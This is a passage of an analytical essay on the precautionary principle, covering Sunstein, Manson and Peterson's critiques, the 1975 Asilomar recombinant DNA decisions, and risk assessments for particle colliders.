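A threshold for critics is useful only if the precautionary principle gives sensible advice once a critic has met that threshold. Some opponents of the principle argue that it never does, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing, or because it conflicts with basic rules of rational choice.

### When holding back also kills

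In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong version of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". He reads it as requiring regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive (from a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But regulation can also endanger people, so the same rule forbids regulation too.

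Medicine has examples of both dangers. The philosopher Martin Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, describes a London drug trial in March 2006 in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill soon after receiving a new antibody. A rule against every possible risk would have forbidden that trial, but it would also have forbidden doctors to withhold streptokinase, which dissolves blood clots, from people having heart attacks.

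A large trial published in 1988 measured the harm of withholding streptokinase. Among 8,595 patients who received a placebo infusion, 1,029 died of heart disease, stroke or another vascular cause within five weeks. Among 8,592 who received the drug, 791 did. At those rates, withholding the drug from 100,000 such patients a year would lead to about 2,800 more deaths a year. Researchers later combined the earlier, smaller trials and found that the benefit had been statistically clear since 1973. Doctors had held back partly because streptokinase can cause bleeding, including in the brain, and partly because most of the individual trials had seemed to fail, as Altman and Bland noted.

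The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein's argument needs two assumptions: that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. Most formulations mention only serious harm, and in many historical cases one side's risks were much larger. Steel's demand for consistency and Gardiner's condition that outcomes be realistic also suggest a remedy, which is to hold the harms of acting and of not acting to the same standard of evidence. For streptokinase, both harms meet any sensible standard because trials measured them. About 100 in every 100,000 treated patients had a confirmed brain haemorrhage, far fewer than the 2,800 lives saved.

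The comparison is harder for research that nobody has examined, because its benefits are as uncertain as its dangers. In 1973 Francis Black could argue that delaying cancer research would lead to more deaths, but he could not tell which experiment would prevent them. Scientists could describe how Berg's postponed experiment might cause harm but had no comparable account of how it might lead to a cure, so judging both by the same standard favoured postponing it.

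Sunstein's argument defeats the strong version as he reads it, along with any rule that counts the harms of research but ignores those of delay. A principle that covers only serious threats with some evidence behind them survives the argument, and Sunstein has himself proposed a version for catastrophic harm. But when the harms on both sides are serious and have some evidence behind them, the principle is not enough to choose between them, and someone has to compare them.

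### Catastrophes on both sides

In 2002 Neil Manson criticized a rule he called the Catastrophe Principle, which bans any activity that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose someone wants to ban an experiment because it could conceivably start a plague. The ban could also cause a catastrophe, since the experiment might have led to the only vaccine against some later plague. If a bare possibility is enough to prohibit something, the rule both requires the ban and forbids it.

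Pascal's wager has the same problem. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God if there is any chance that God exists, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. But there could also be a god who rewards only unbelievers, and then the same reasoning favors unbelief. The two possibilities would cancel out only if they were equally likely and equally important. Nobody knows whether they are, so the reasoning gives no grounds for choosing between belief and unbelief.

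The usual reply is to count only plausible threats. Resnik's version of the principle does this, and he distinguishes plausibility from probability. A threat can be plausible, he says, even if people think it almost impossible. This distinction is useful when probabilities are missing, because a biologist can still ask whether known facts support each step from the experiment to the plague, even though nobody can apply a numerical rule such as "ignore anything below one in a million".

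But a critic can make a threat seem more plausible by adding details that make it less likely. "A flask breaks, a technician inhales the contents, and she boards a flight that evening" sounds more realistic than "the experiment starts a plague", but it cannot be more probable, because it describes only one way the experiment could start a plague. If a story has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 3% chance of happening.

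Manson's argument rules out acting on bare possibilities, but hardly any official text requires this. With a plausibility threshold, the principle can guide decisions again when known facts make only one of the two catastrophes plausible. Setting that threshold brings back Turner and Hartzell's threshold problem, since a very low one would let in the lost vaccine as well as the plague.

### Peterson's theorems

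In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Peterson presented two theorems to show that no version of the principle can meet reasonable conditions on rational choice. He calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to trigger the principle. He assumes that we can rank outcomes by likelihood, but not that we know their exact probabilities. The percentages below only illustrate this ranking.

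His first theorem concerns a version on which two plans are equally good if they are equally likely to have a fatal outcome. He combines this with the condition that, other things being equal, a plan is better if its worse outcomes are less likely. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, gives a short proof that these two conditions already conflict. Consider two research plans:

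| | No deaths | A thousand deaths | A million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Plan B | 97% | 1% | 2% |

Both plans have a 3% chance of a fatal outcome, so the first condition makes them equally good. But the worse of the two disasters is more likely under plan B, so the second condition makes plan A better. Defenders of precaution can avoid this contradiction by denying that an equal chance of catastrophe makes plans equally good. They lose little by denying it, since nobody should treat a thousand deaths and a million deaths as equally bad.

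It is harder to escape the second theorem, which uses four conditions:

- Precaution: if the fatal outcomes of two plans are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely, the decision-maker should prefer the plan whose fatal outcome is less likely, as long as the difference is big enough.
- Trade-offs, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition: a better chance of a good outcome can exactly make up for some noticeable increase in the chance of a fatal one.
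- Order: the decision-maker can compare any two plans, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Dominance: nobody should prefer one plan to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Suppose a "big enough" difference is three percentage points, and start with a plan that has a 1% chance of a fatal outcome. The conflict then arises in four steps:

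1. By the trade-off condition, a second plan with a 2% chance of a fatal outcome can be equally good if it is more likely to produce a cure.
2. In the same way, a third plan with a 3% chance can be as good as the second, and a fourth with a 4% chance can be as good as the third.
3. By the order condition, the fourth plan is as good as the first.
4. The fourth plan is three points more likely to be fatal than the first, so by the precaution condition the first is better.

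Each increase is too small to trigger precaution, but together they are large enough to do so. This version of the argument follows *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018), which strengthened the theorem and found that it does not need the dominance condition.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic but rejects the conditions, mainly the one about trade-offs. People call an outcome fatal because they think ordinary benefits cannot make up for it, so anyone who accepts this kind of precaution has already rejected such trade-offs. In a second article, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), he writes that such a person is "just being inconsistent with something she does not adhere to".

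He also argues that Peterson's precaution condition misrepresents the principle, because it considers only the likeliest fatal outcome of each plan. In his example, a team can repair a leak in a nuclear plant in two ways. The first method kills the team in one situation, which has a 5% chance of occurring. The second kills them if any one of ten devices explodes, and each device has a 2% chance of being the one that does. The second method is four times as dangerous, at 20%, but Peterson's condition favours it because 2% is lower than 5%. Stefánsson answers that the ten explosions should count as a single outcome, since they all kill the team. He concedes that plans with several different fatal outcomes remain a problem, but a general principle should also work for plans with only one, like the four above.

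Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, and people often invoke precaution because they lack such a list. This limits the theorem, but Stefánsson points out that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule of any kind for those situations.

The dispute is therefore about trade-offs. Stefánsson thinks that most defenders of precaution accept some of them, and gives the example of AI research. Many scholars have warned that it could lead to catastrophe, yet most people support it for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. He also shows that the conflict arises if the benefits at least make up for the danger, even if they don't exactly balance it. Stewart's condition is weaker still. It requires only one pair of plans for which choosing the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe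 is acceptable.

Peterson has not shown that precaution contradicts itself, but his theorem does show a drawback of turning precaution into a fixed rule. Anyone who keeps both precaution and order must hold that at some point no benefit, however large, could justify even a small further increase in the chance of catastrophe. Steel accepts a conclusion of this kind. He told Stefánsson that he takes the results to show which other principles a defender of precaution must reject.

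A defender could instead set a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe, and allow trade-offs below it. This avoids the conflict with the order condition, but Stefánsson finds another problem. Suppose laboratories propose ten independent experiments, each with a 0.5% chance of the same catastrophe. A committee would approve each experiment if it considered them separately but refuse all ten as a group, because their combined chance of catastrophe is about 4.9%. To be consistent, he argues, the committee would have to assess together every experiment anyone will ever propose, which is impossible.

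The committee could instead keep a running total. The first two experiments would bring the total to just under 1%, and the committee would refuse the third even if it were identical to the first. This may seem unfair to the third applicant, but fishing quotas work in much the same way. The more serious difficulty is that the committee can keep a total only if it has figures to add.

### Counting alarming evidence twice

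In a 2002 article about extending the human lifespan, John Harris and Søren Holm objected that giving extra weight to evidence of harm distorts beliefs. They thought that in the long run this weighting would hold back science and might do more harm than it prevented.

The distortion can be severe enough that a scientist never learns that a harmless substance is safe. Suppose scientists start by giving such a substance a 10% chance of being hazardous, and each study has a two-in-three chance of giving the right answer. Out of nine studies, about three will wrongly point to harm and six will point to safety. A scientist who weighs them equally ends up with a 1.4% chance of hazard. A scientist who counts every alarming study twice still has a 10% chance, because three alarming studies counted twice balance six reassuring ones. More studies would not help, because about a third of them would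 still be alarming.

A regulator can avoid this by putting her caution into the limit on acceptable risk instead of into her beliefs. She could accept the figure of 1.4% and still refuse to approve anything with more than a 1% chance of hazard. One more reassuring study would bring the figure down to 0.7%, and she would then approve the substance. Peterson takes almost the opposite view, that the principle can guide what decision-makers believe but not how they act. If that means counting alarming evidence twice, the example suggests that he has it backwards.

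Keeping the two apart isn't always possible, as the dioxin study showed. If a cautious pathologist calls every borderline growth a tumour and a cautious regulator then applies a strict limit, caution has affected the decision twice. Pathologists could reduce this problem by also reporting the count without the borderline growths.

### Is it only cost-benefit analysis?

A principle that compares the harms on both sides and doesn't let caution affect how the evidence is assessed starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Greg Bognar argues that the principle is redundant. He compares Gardiner's version with a rule that treats outcomes as equally likely when their probabilities are unknown and picks the option with the best average result. According to Bognar, this rule leads to the same choice wherever Gardiner's version applies, and also covers many other cases.

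But the advice then depends on how someone lists the outcomes. A laboratory that lists "safe" and "harmful" would put the chance of harm at 50%. If it lists "safe", "harmful to staff" and "harmful to the public", the figure is 67%, and if it lists three kinds of success and one kind of harm, the figure is 25%. The figure changes even though the evidence about the experiment is the same. Sven Ove Hansson calls this way of thinking the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats unknown odds as if they were known, as they are in a casino.

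Sunstein makes a related charge that the weak version of the principle is trivial, because nobody really demands full certainty before taking precautions. Steel answers that it still rules out some ways of deciding, such as a method that works only with numerical probabilities and would lead to inaction whenever they are missing. The history of asbestos also suggests that people do use missing proof as a reason to wait. And as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, ordinary risk management allows precaution but does not demand it.

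Stewart discusses a rule that shows more exactly where precaution and cost-benefit analysis differ. The decision-maker considers every assignment of probabilities that the evidence allows, and discards any option that is not best under at least one of them. She then works out how well each remaining option does on average under the assignment least favourable to it, and picks the option with the highest average.

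Consider again a laboratory whose research is worth 100 if safe and does 1,000 worth of harm if not, and suppose the evidence supports any chance of harm from 1% to 15%. The research is worth 89 on average at 1% and −65 at 15%, while dropping it is worth 0. Starting is therefore best at 1% and dropping it is best at 15%, so both options pass the first step. In the second step, the laboratory compares the lowest average for each option, −65 and 0, and drops the research. An analyst who used the middle of the range, 8%, would have valued the research at 12 and gone ahead.

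For a simple choice like this one, the rule means comparing the top of the range, rather than the middle, with the break-even point of 9.1%. If the evidence supports only one probability, the two methods give the same answer. The redundancy objection is therefore right about well-studied risks, but not about research that hardly anyone has tested, where the range is wide.

Paul Bartha and his colleagues prefer to put avoiding catastrophe first and compare averages afterwards. That order is stricter, and it makes the definition of a catastrophe very important. Under Stewart's rule, the top of the range matters most, so a critic could stop the research just by persuading people that 10% is possible. She should have to defend that figure with evidence, and the laboratory should be able to challenge it with a study. If the study lowered the top of the range from 15% to 9%, the research could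 go ahead, even if the best guess stayed at 8%.

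## Was the caution over recombinant DNA justified?

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause that Berg's letter had begun the previous July. Nobody knew whether gut bacteria carrying the genes of a tumour virus could give anyone cancer. The most direct way to find out was to make such bacteria and test them, which the letter had asked scientists not to do. Fredrickson quotes Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, who wondered how anyone could learn the truth "without experimenting . . . without taking a minimum of risk".

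The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky later based a general argument against precaution on this problem in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything until they know it will do no harm. Like the strong version of the precautionary principle, this rule stops people from getting the knowledge it requires. It also leaves old dangers in place, because nobody discovers the safer alternatives. Wildavsky preferred many small trials by different people, who could notice their mistakes and correct them.

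His argument is weaker for organisms that can spread, because a mistake may be large and irreversible. But his preference for small trials suggests changing the experiment so that a mistake stays small, as the scientists at Asilomar tried to do.

### The containment scheme

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out the conference's plan. The first step was to estimate the risk of each class of experiment, mainly from the DNA's source and what it might do in its new host. The conference admitted that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The second step was to match the precautions to the estimated risk.

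| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and DNA carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary ones |
| Low | Putting frog DNA into bacteria | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays | The safest available |
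| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or most animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure | Ones that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that might create a severe disease or severe ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested ones that grow only in the laboratory |

The last column was the most original part of the scheme. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, urged his colleagues to build bacteria and DNA carriers that could not survive if they escaped. The idea was not entirely new, but his enthusiasm spread to others. A group of researchers stayed up late that night and had designed a safer virus for carrying genes into bacteria by morning.

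This biological containment was valuable because it did not depend on people being careful. Suppose one experiment in 100 lets some bacteria out of the laboratory, and weakened bacteria have a one in a million chance of establishing themselves outside. If the two barriers fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. The conference rightly told researchers to test their weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of the episode's possible lessons for people preparing for AI risks, reports that the weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. If their real chance of establishing themselves outside had been one in 1,000, the combined risk would have been one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times higher than planned but still 1,000 times lower than with the laboratory barrier alone.

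The third step was to keep postponing a few experiments that no available barrier made safe enough. These were cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. But scientists could now join tumour-virus DNA to plasmids, which the 1974 letter had deferred, if they used moderate containment and weakened bacteria.

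Finally, the precautions were to be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. This answers Kourilsky's question reasonably well, because researchers could run the suspect experiments behind barriers and lower or raise the barriers based on the results. But experiments on how genes work do not automatically show whether the bacteria are dangerous. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survived outdoors, and that the biologists who joined DNA did not usually study this. They asked for this research to have high priority, but did not name anyone to do it or set a date.

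### The vote, and who was missing

On the last morning, Brenner forced a vote on whether work should proceed "with appropriate safeguards". An overwhelming majority agreed. Participants voted on the whole statement just before lunch, in some confusion, and only four or five opposed it. Fredrickson names Joshua Lederberg, James Watson and Stanley Cohen as opponents. Kourilsky and Waclaw Szybalski later said they had voted against it too. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. The next day, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

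The large majority is less impressive than it sounds because Berg had chosen the participants, mainly people who did this research or knew a great deal about it. Kourilsky regretted the absence of ecologists with a global view. Andrew Lewis also disagreed with his working group for a while. In a minority report, he asked scientists not to join animal-virus DNA until they had developed DNA carriers that were safe in theory. The group then largely accepted his position.

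The sharpest criticism came from Science for the People, an organisation of politically active scientists. In an open letter to the conference, its members denied that molecular biologists could regulate the research wisely by themselves. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The organisation's later article, *Dealing With Experts*, argued that the gravest threat probably lay in the technology's eventual uses, and that experts' estimates of risk and benefit depended partly on their values and circumstances.

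The conference organisers, who included the NIH biochemist Maxine Singer, deliberately left out military uses and the genetic engineering of people. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, explain that there was too little time and that such applications were still speculative. This is a fair defence of a meeting that lasted three and a half days, but a weaker defence of leaving the public out, because the question of how much risk laboratories may impose on their neighbours was not speculative.

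The scientists also had an interest in reaching agreement. On the evening before the vote, the law professor Roger Dworkin warned them about lawsuits and suggested that the US secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. According to Fredrickson, this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. Grace doubts whether they would have stopped a large part of the field if the danger had looked worse but the evidence had remained weak. Their wish to continue working and avoid outside regulation would have counted against stopping.

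### How the evidence came in

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease and related fields met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in most recombinant DNA work, could become dangerous. The strain came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s, and after decades in laboratories it had largely lost its ability to live in people. When researchers fed it to volunteers, it did not normally establish itself in the gut. A bacterium also needs a set of specialised genes to cause an epidemic, so adding one piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to be enough. The participants concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident.

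This made the first step in the chain of events that had worried Robert Pollack in 1971 less likely. Some danger remained, because K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria before it died. But those genes would probably disappear unless they helped their new hosts compete.

Some of this evidence had been available at Asilomar. Two British researchers, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments there suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group had also calculated how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to consider such calculations properly. The participants might have chosen somewhat milder rules if the conference had lasted longer or included more specialists in gut infections.

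The NIH also ran a direct test with polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in hamsters. Polyoma suited the test because infection is easy to detect in mice and the virus was not known to harm people. The researchers first measured how infectious the virus's DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus. Injecting between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram was still enough, on average, to infect a mouse. But animals that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. For mice, this result supports Berg's 1971 guess that DNA would break down easily in the gut.

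In the main experiments, the researchers joined polyoma DNA to a plasmid and put the joined DNA into weakened *E. coli*. They worked in a maximum-containment laboratory. The 1974 letter had asked scientists to postpone this kind of work, so the safety test was possible only because the pause had ended. Mice that swallowed the living bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected, although some preparations of the joined DNA were infectious when injected without bacteria.

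The historian Susan Wright has criticised both the design and the publicity. According to the environmental magazine Grist, she wrote an article describing the transcript of a 1976 planning meeting at the NIH. Some virologists there recognised that using known disease-causing bacteria would make the test more scientific, but worried that it would be politically unwise. One of them said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology." Her book, *Molecular Politics*, also discusses Falmouth and the new experiments in a chapter called "The Politics of Risk Assessment".

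Wright's criticism of the design is sound. A weakened bacterium dies quickly in the gut, so a test that uses it has little power to detect a danger from a hardier one. The NIH could reply that its rules required weakened bacteria for such experiments, so the test examined what laboratories would actually do. The result is therefore a good reason to let laboratories continue under those rules, but it is poor evidence for letting them switch to hardier bacteria.

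According to Grist, the claim that "this form of research is perfectly safe" was made at an NIH press conference in 1979. Evidence from one virus and a weakened host could not justify such a broad claim. Grist's own account is not entirely reliable. It says that the bacteria gave some animals tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal, but the team published its tumour tests on hamsters in *Science* that September.

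By about 1978, signers of the 1974 letter had drafted a statement opposing a special law on recombinant DNA. They wrote that they had called for the pause on the basis of conjecture, without scientific evidence of a hazard, and that they now considered their fears exaggerated. They added that more than 250 investigations had produced no sign of harm. By the rule of three, 250 harmless investigations are compatible with a harm rate of up to 1.2%, even if somebody would have noticed every case, so this record alone was weak evidence of safety. The findings about K-12 were much stronger evidence because they explained why harm was unlikely.

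The NIH issued its first full guidelines in 1976 and substantially relaxed them in December 1978. It then revised them about every three months. In 1995, Berg and Singer reported that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools included some in their lessons. By then, scientists had carried out millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Many of these took place after the NIH had dropped the strict rules, so the rules cannot be the main reason for the good safety record.

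### What the caution cost

The formal pause lasted seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975, and the restrictions that followed lasted nearly four years. Under those restrictions, some researchers had to use secure laboratories, which were scarce, and others had to wait for weakened bacteria. Berg's private caution may have delayed research too. Yi reports that by June 1971 Janet Mertz had isolated the plasmid she needed and shown that it could go back into *E. coli*. She still had to join the virus to it and get the result to multiply, but if she had succeeded soon afterwards, scientists might have been able to clone genes a year or more before Boyer and Cohen did in 1973.

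There is no good measurement of how much the delay harmed patients, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose medicines based on recombinant DNA would eventually save 1,000 lives a year, and that delaying the research delayed the medicines by the same amount. If the pause stopped a fifth of the research for seven months, it delayed the medicines by about 1.4 months, and roughly 120 lives were lost. A much more pessimistic assumption is that the pause stopped all the research for seven months, and that the later rules then slowed it by a quarter for 46 months. The delay would then be about 18.5 months, and the loss roughly 1,540 lives.

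Suppose the disaster that scientists feared would have killed a million people, and that the precautions halved its probability. The precautions would then have been worth 120 lives if the original probability was at least 0.024%, and 1,540 lives if it was at least 0.31%. A fear could therefore have justified a short, narrow pause without justifying years of heavy restrictions.

The actual delays in medicine may have been shorter than this. Berg and Singer recall that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted because manipulating genes was harder than it had looked. Research time lost to the rules would have mattered less if companies were going to spend years solving other problems anyway.

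### A good decision with a harmless outcome

Berg and Singer concede that the people who saw no risk in 1975 were right about the danger. Watson went further and called the moratorium a mistake, although he had signed the letter. He had taken such risks seriously in January 1973, when he objected to Francis Black's remark about accepting five or ten deaths, because the victims could easily be people with no connection to the research. But at Asilomar two years later he called for an end to the moratorium without the strict rules that a working group had proposed. According to Fredrickson, Singer immediately demanded to know what had changed in six months.

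She had a point, because very little of the reassuring evidence was available by then. People can only base a decision on what they know, or could reasonably find out, when they make it. Fredrickson therefore wants to judge the conference without counting the disasters that never happened or the discoveries that followed. He ran the NIH when it wrote and relaxed the guidelines, so he is not neutral, but the rule is sensible.

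The harmless outcome is also weak evidence about who judged the risk best in 1974. Suppose one adviser had put the chance of serious harm at 1% and another at 10%. The first would have thought a harmless outcome 99% likely and the second 90%, so seeing one shifts the odds towards the first adviser by a factor of only 1.1. Grace adds that scientists who called for caution did not necessarily think harm was likely. She considers their predictions less accurate than those of people who thought the risk even smaller, but finds no strong evidence that they should have known better.

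Whether they chose well then depends on how likely they could reasonably have thought a disaster was. A one in ten chance at each of the four steps from altered bacterium to cancer gives 0.01%, which is slightly too low to justify even the narrow pause in the calculation above. But the letter also covered toxins and antibiotic resistance, and nobody had figures good enough to rule out a total probability several times higher. The pause therefore seems reasonable, especially as it led to a meeting and a containment scheme within months.

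The restrictions became harder to defend over time. Until the middle of 1977, the NIH had good reason to keep most of them, because the studies the conference had asked for were still coming in. But after the Falmouth meeting, the NIH took about eighteen months to make a major revision of the guidelines. Some delay was unavoidable, since the public was worried and Congress was considering new laws. Even so, the rules were meant to follow the evidence, and the NIH should have relaxed them sooner for K-12.

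Berg and Singer still regard the adjustable guidelines as a model for other hazards. They contrast the guidelines with rules that governments adopt only after a disaster, or keep after learning that a risk is minimal. Berg also argued in 2004 that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work. Because of the caution, many biochemists also finally learned to handle microbes safely, which would have been useful even if everyone had known that recombinant DNA was harmless.

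Around the conference's fiftieth anniversary, several historians and broadcasters asked again who should have decided. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) retells the hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard needed the city's permission for a new laboratory, and asks how much say the public should have in research. The historian Luis Campos discusses the same hearings in Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, beginning with a protester's sign that read "No recombination without representation!"

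Events in Cambridge suggest that such public involvement need not end in a ban, which many scientists in the 1970s feared. The city halted some of the research for a time and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, which was close to what the scientists at Asilomar had decided for themselves.

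## How have other fields treated research dangers that nobody had observed?

Physicists, flu researchers and synthetic biologists have all had to decide about experiments that some people thought could kill millions, although no such experiment ever had. The physicists went ahead. The flu researchers paused and then resumed, and the United States has since decided to stop funding the most dangerous part of their work. Many of the synthetic biologists want nobody to start the experiments. The three groups feared different mechanisms, had different evidence in advance and put the burden of proof on different people.

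### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The greatest worry was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a third kind of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. A dangerous strangelet would absorb the nuclei around it until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, this could happen only if stable strange matter existed, some of it could carry a negative charge, the collider could produce it, and the lump survived slowing down and kept growing. Other worries were black holes and vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop to a lower energy state and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything.

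The physicist Frank Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his comments set off a surge of press inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts that Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed a committee to investigate. Its four physicists, including Wilczek, concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physics firmly excluded all three disaster scenarios they considered. They saw no reason to delay the collider, and it went ahead.

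The laboratory had therefore accepted the burden of producing evidence, but it had also chosen the people who judged that evidence. No one set a standard of proof. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, notes that the reviewers expressly declined, in a later version of their report, to decide how much risk was acceptable.

Part of the evidence for safety was theoretical. Searches at less powerful accelerators had also found no strangelets. The most persuasive evidence came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) gives figures for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine at CERN near Geneva. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at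 least the same energy have hit the Earth since it formed, enough for well over 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun's surface is 10,000 times larger than the Earth's, so the Sun has been through the equivalent of about a billion programmes and still exists.

The Moon has survived an enormous number of cosmic-ray collisions, but those collisions are not quite the same as the ones in a collider. A cosmic ray hits matter that is standing still, so anything it creates flies on at high speed and might pass through the Moon without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave slow debris. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how three physicists addressed this difference by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from these collisions would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and destroy those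 stars. The physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the risk from RHIC below two in a billion per year.

Kent found ways such limits could fail if strangelets had particularly unfortunate properties, though he added that this did not affect the theoretical arguments. People also drew careless conclusions from the limits. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* quotes a claim that it would be "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". The limit of two in a billion per year would allow about a 63% chance of disaster over that time.

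### How Tegmark and Bostrom got round survival

Earth's survival is weak evidence that planet-destroying catastrophes are rare, because nobody would have been here to observe the alternative. Ćirković and colleagues described this observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, therefore looked for evidence that people could have observed whether or not a catastrophe had happened. If strangelets or black holes had consumed Mars, astronomers would still be here to notice. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has been consumed in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than twice that old.

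This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, because its effects would travel at the speed of light and nobody could see them coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed. Suppose vacuum decay destroyed half of the surviving regions of space every 100 million years. A planet that formed a billion years later than another would be about 1,000 times less likely to last until observers evolved, so almost all observers would live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be very unlikely if such catastrophes were common. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven reviewers had estimated that nature would set off any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider. Combining the two figures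 gives a risk from colliders of less than one in a trillion per year.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the Earth's formation date is weak evidence about most catastrophes, because the argument works only if places are at risk before their planets form. Hostile robots from space, another of Tegmark and Bostrom's examples, would be more likely to attack an existing planet than to wait for one to form. The objection is right about robots and strangelets, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to, because vacuum decay can ruin a region before any planet forms there, and the other planets and the old stars provide separate evidence about strangelets. The figure of one in a trillion still depends on the Brookhaven estimate of 1,000, which Tegmark and Bostrom adopted without checking.

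### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any argument for safety may contain a mistake. If physicists calculate that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, Ord and colleagues point out, they have given the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that disaster would have a one in 1,000 chance if it were. Then

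P(disaster) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so a smaller original estimate would hardly lower the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same two assumptions about flaws, the total would still be about one in a million.

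A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet calculation had about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Experts have also made such mistakes when lives were at stake. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected its safety argument for the selection effect.

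That last example also shows why the probability of disaster given a flaw is so hard to choose. The RHIC argument was flawed, but correcting it lowered the upper limit on the risk. Even when a proof of safety contains a mistake, a strangelet disaster can happen only if all the conditions for one hold. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million, instead of one in 1,000, gets a total risk of about two in a billion.

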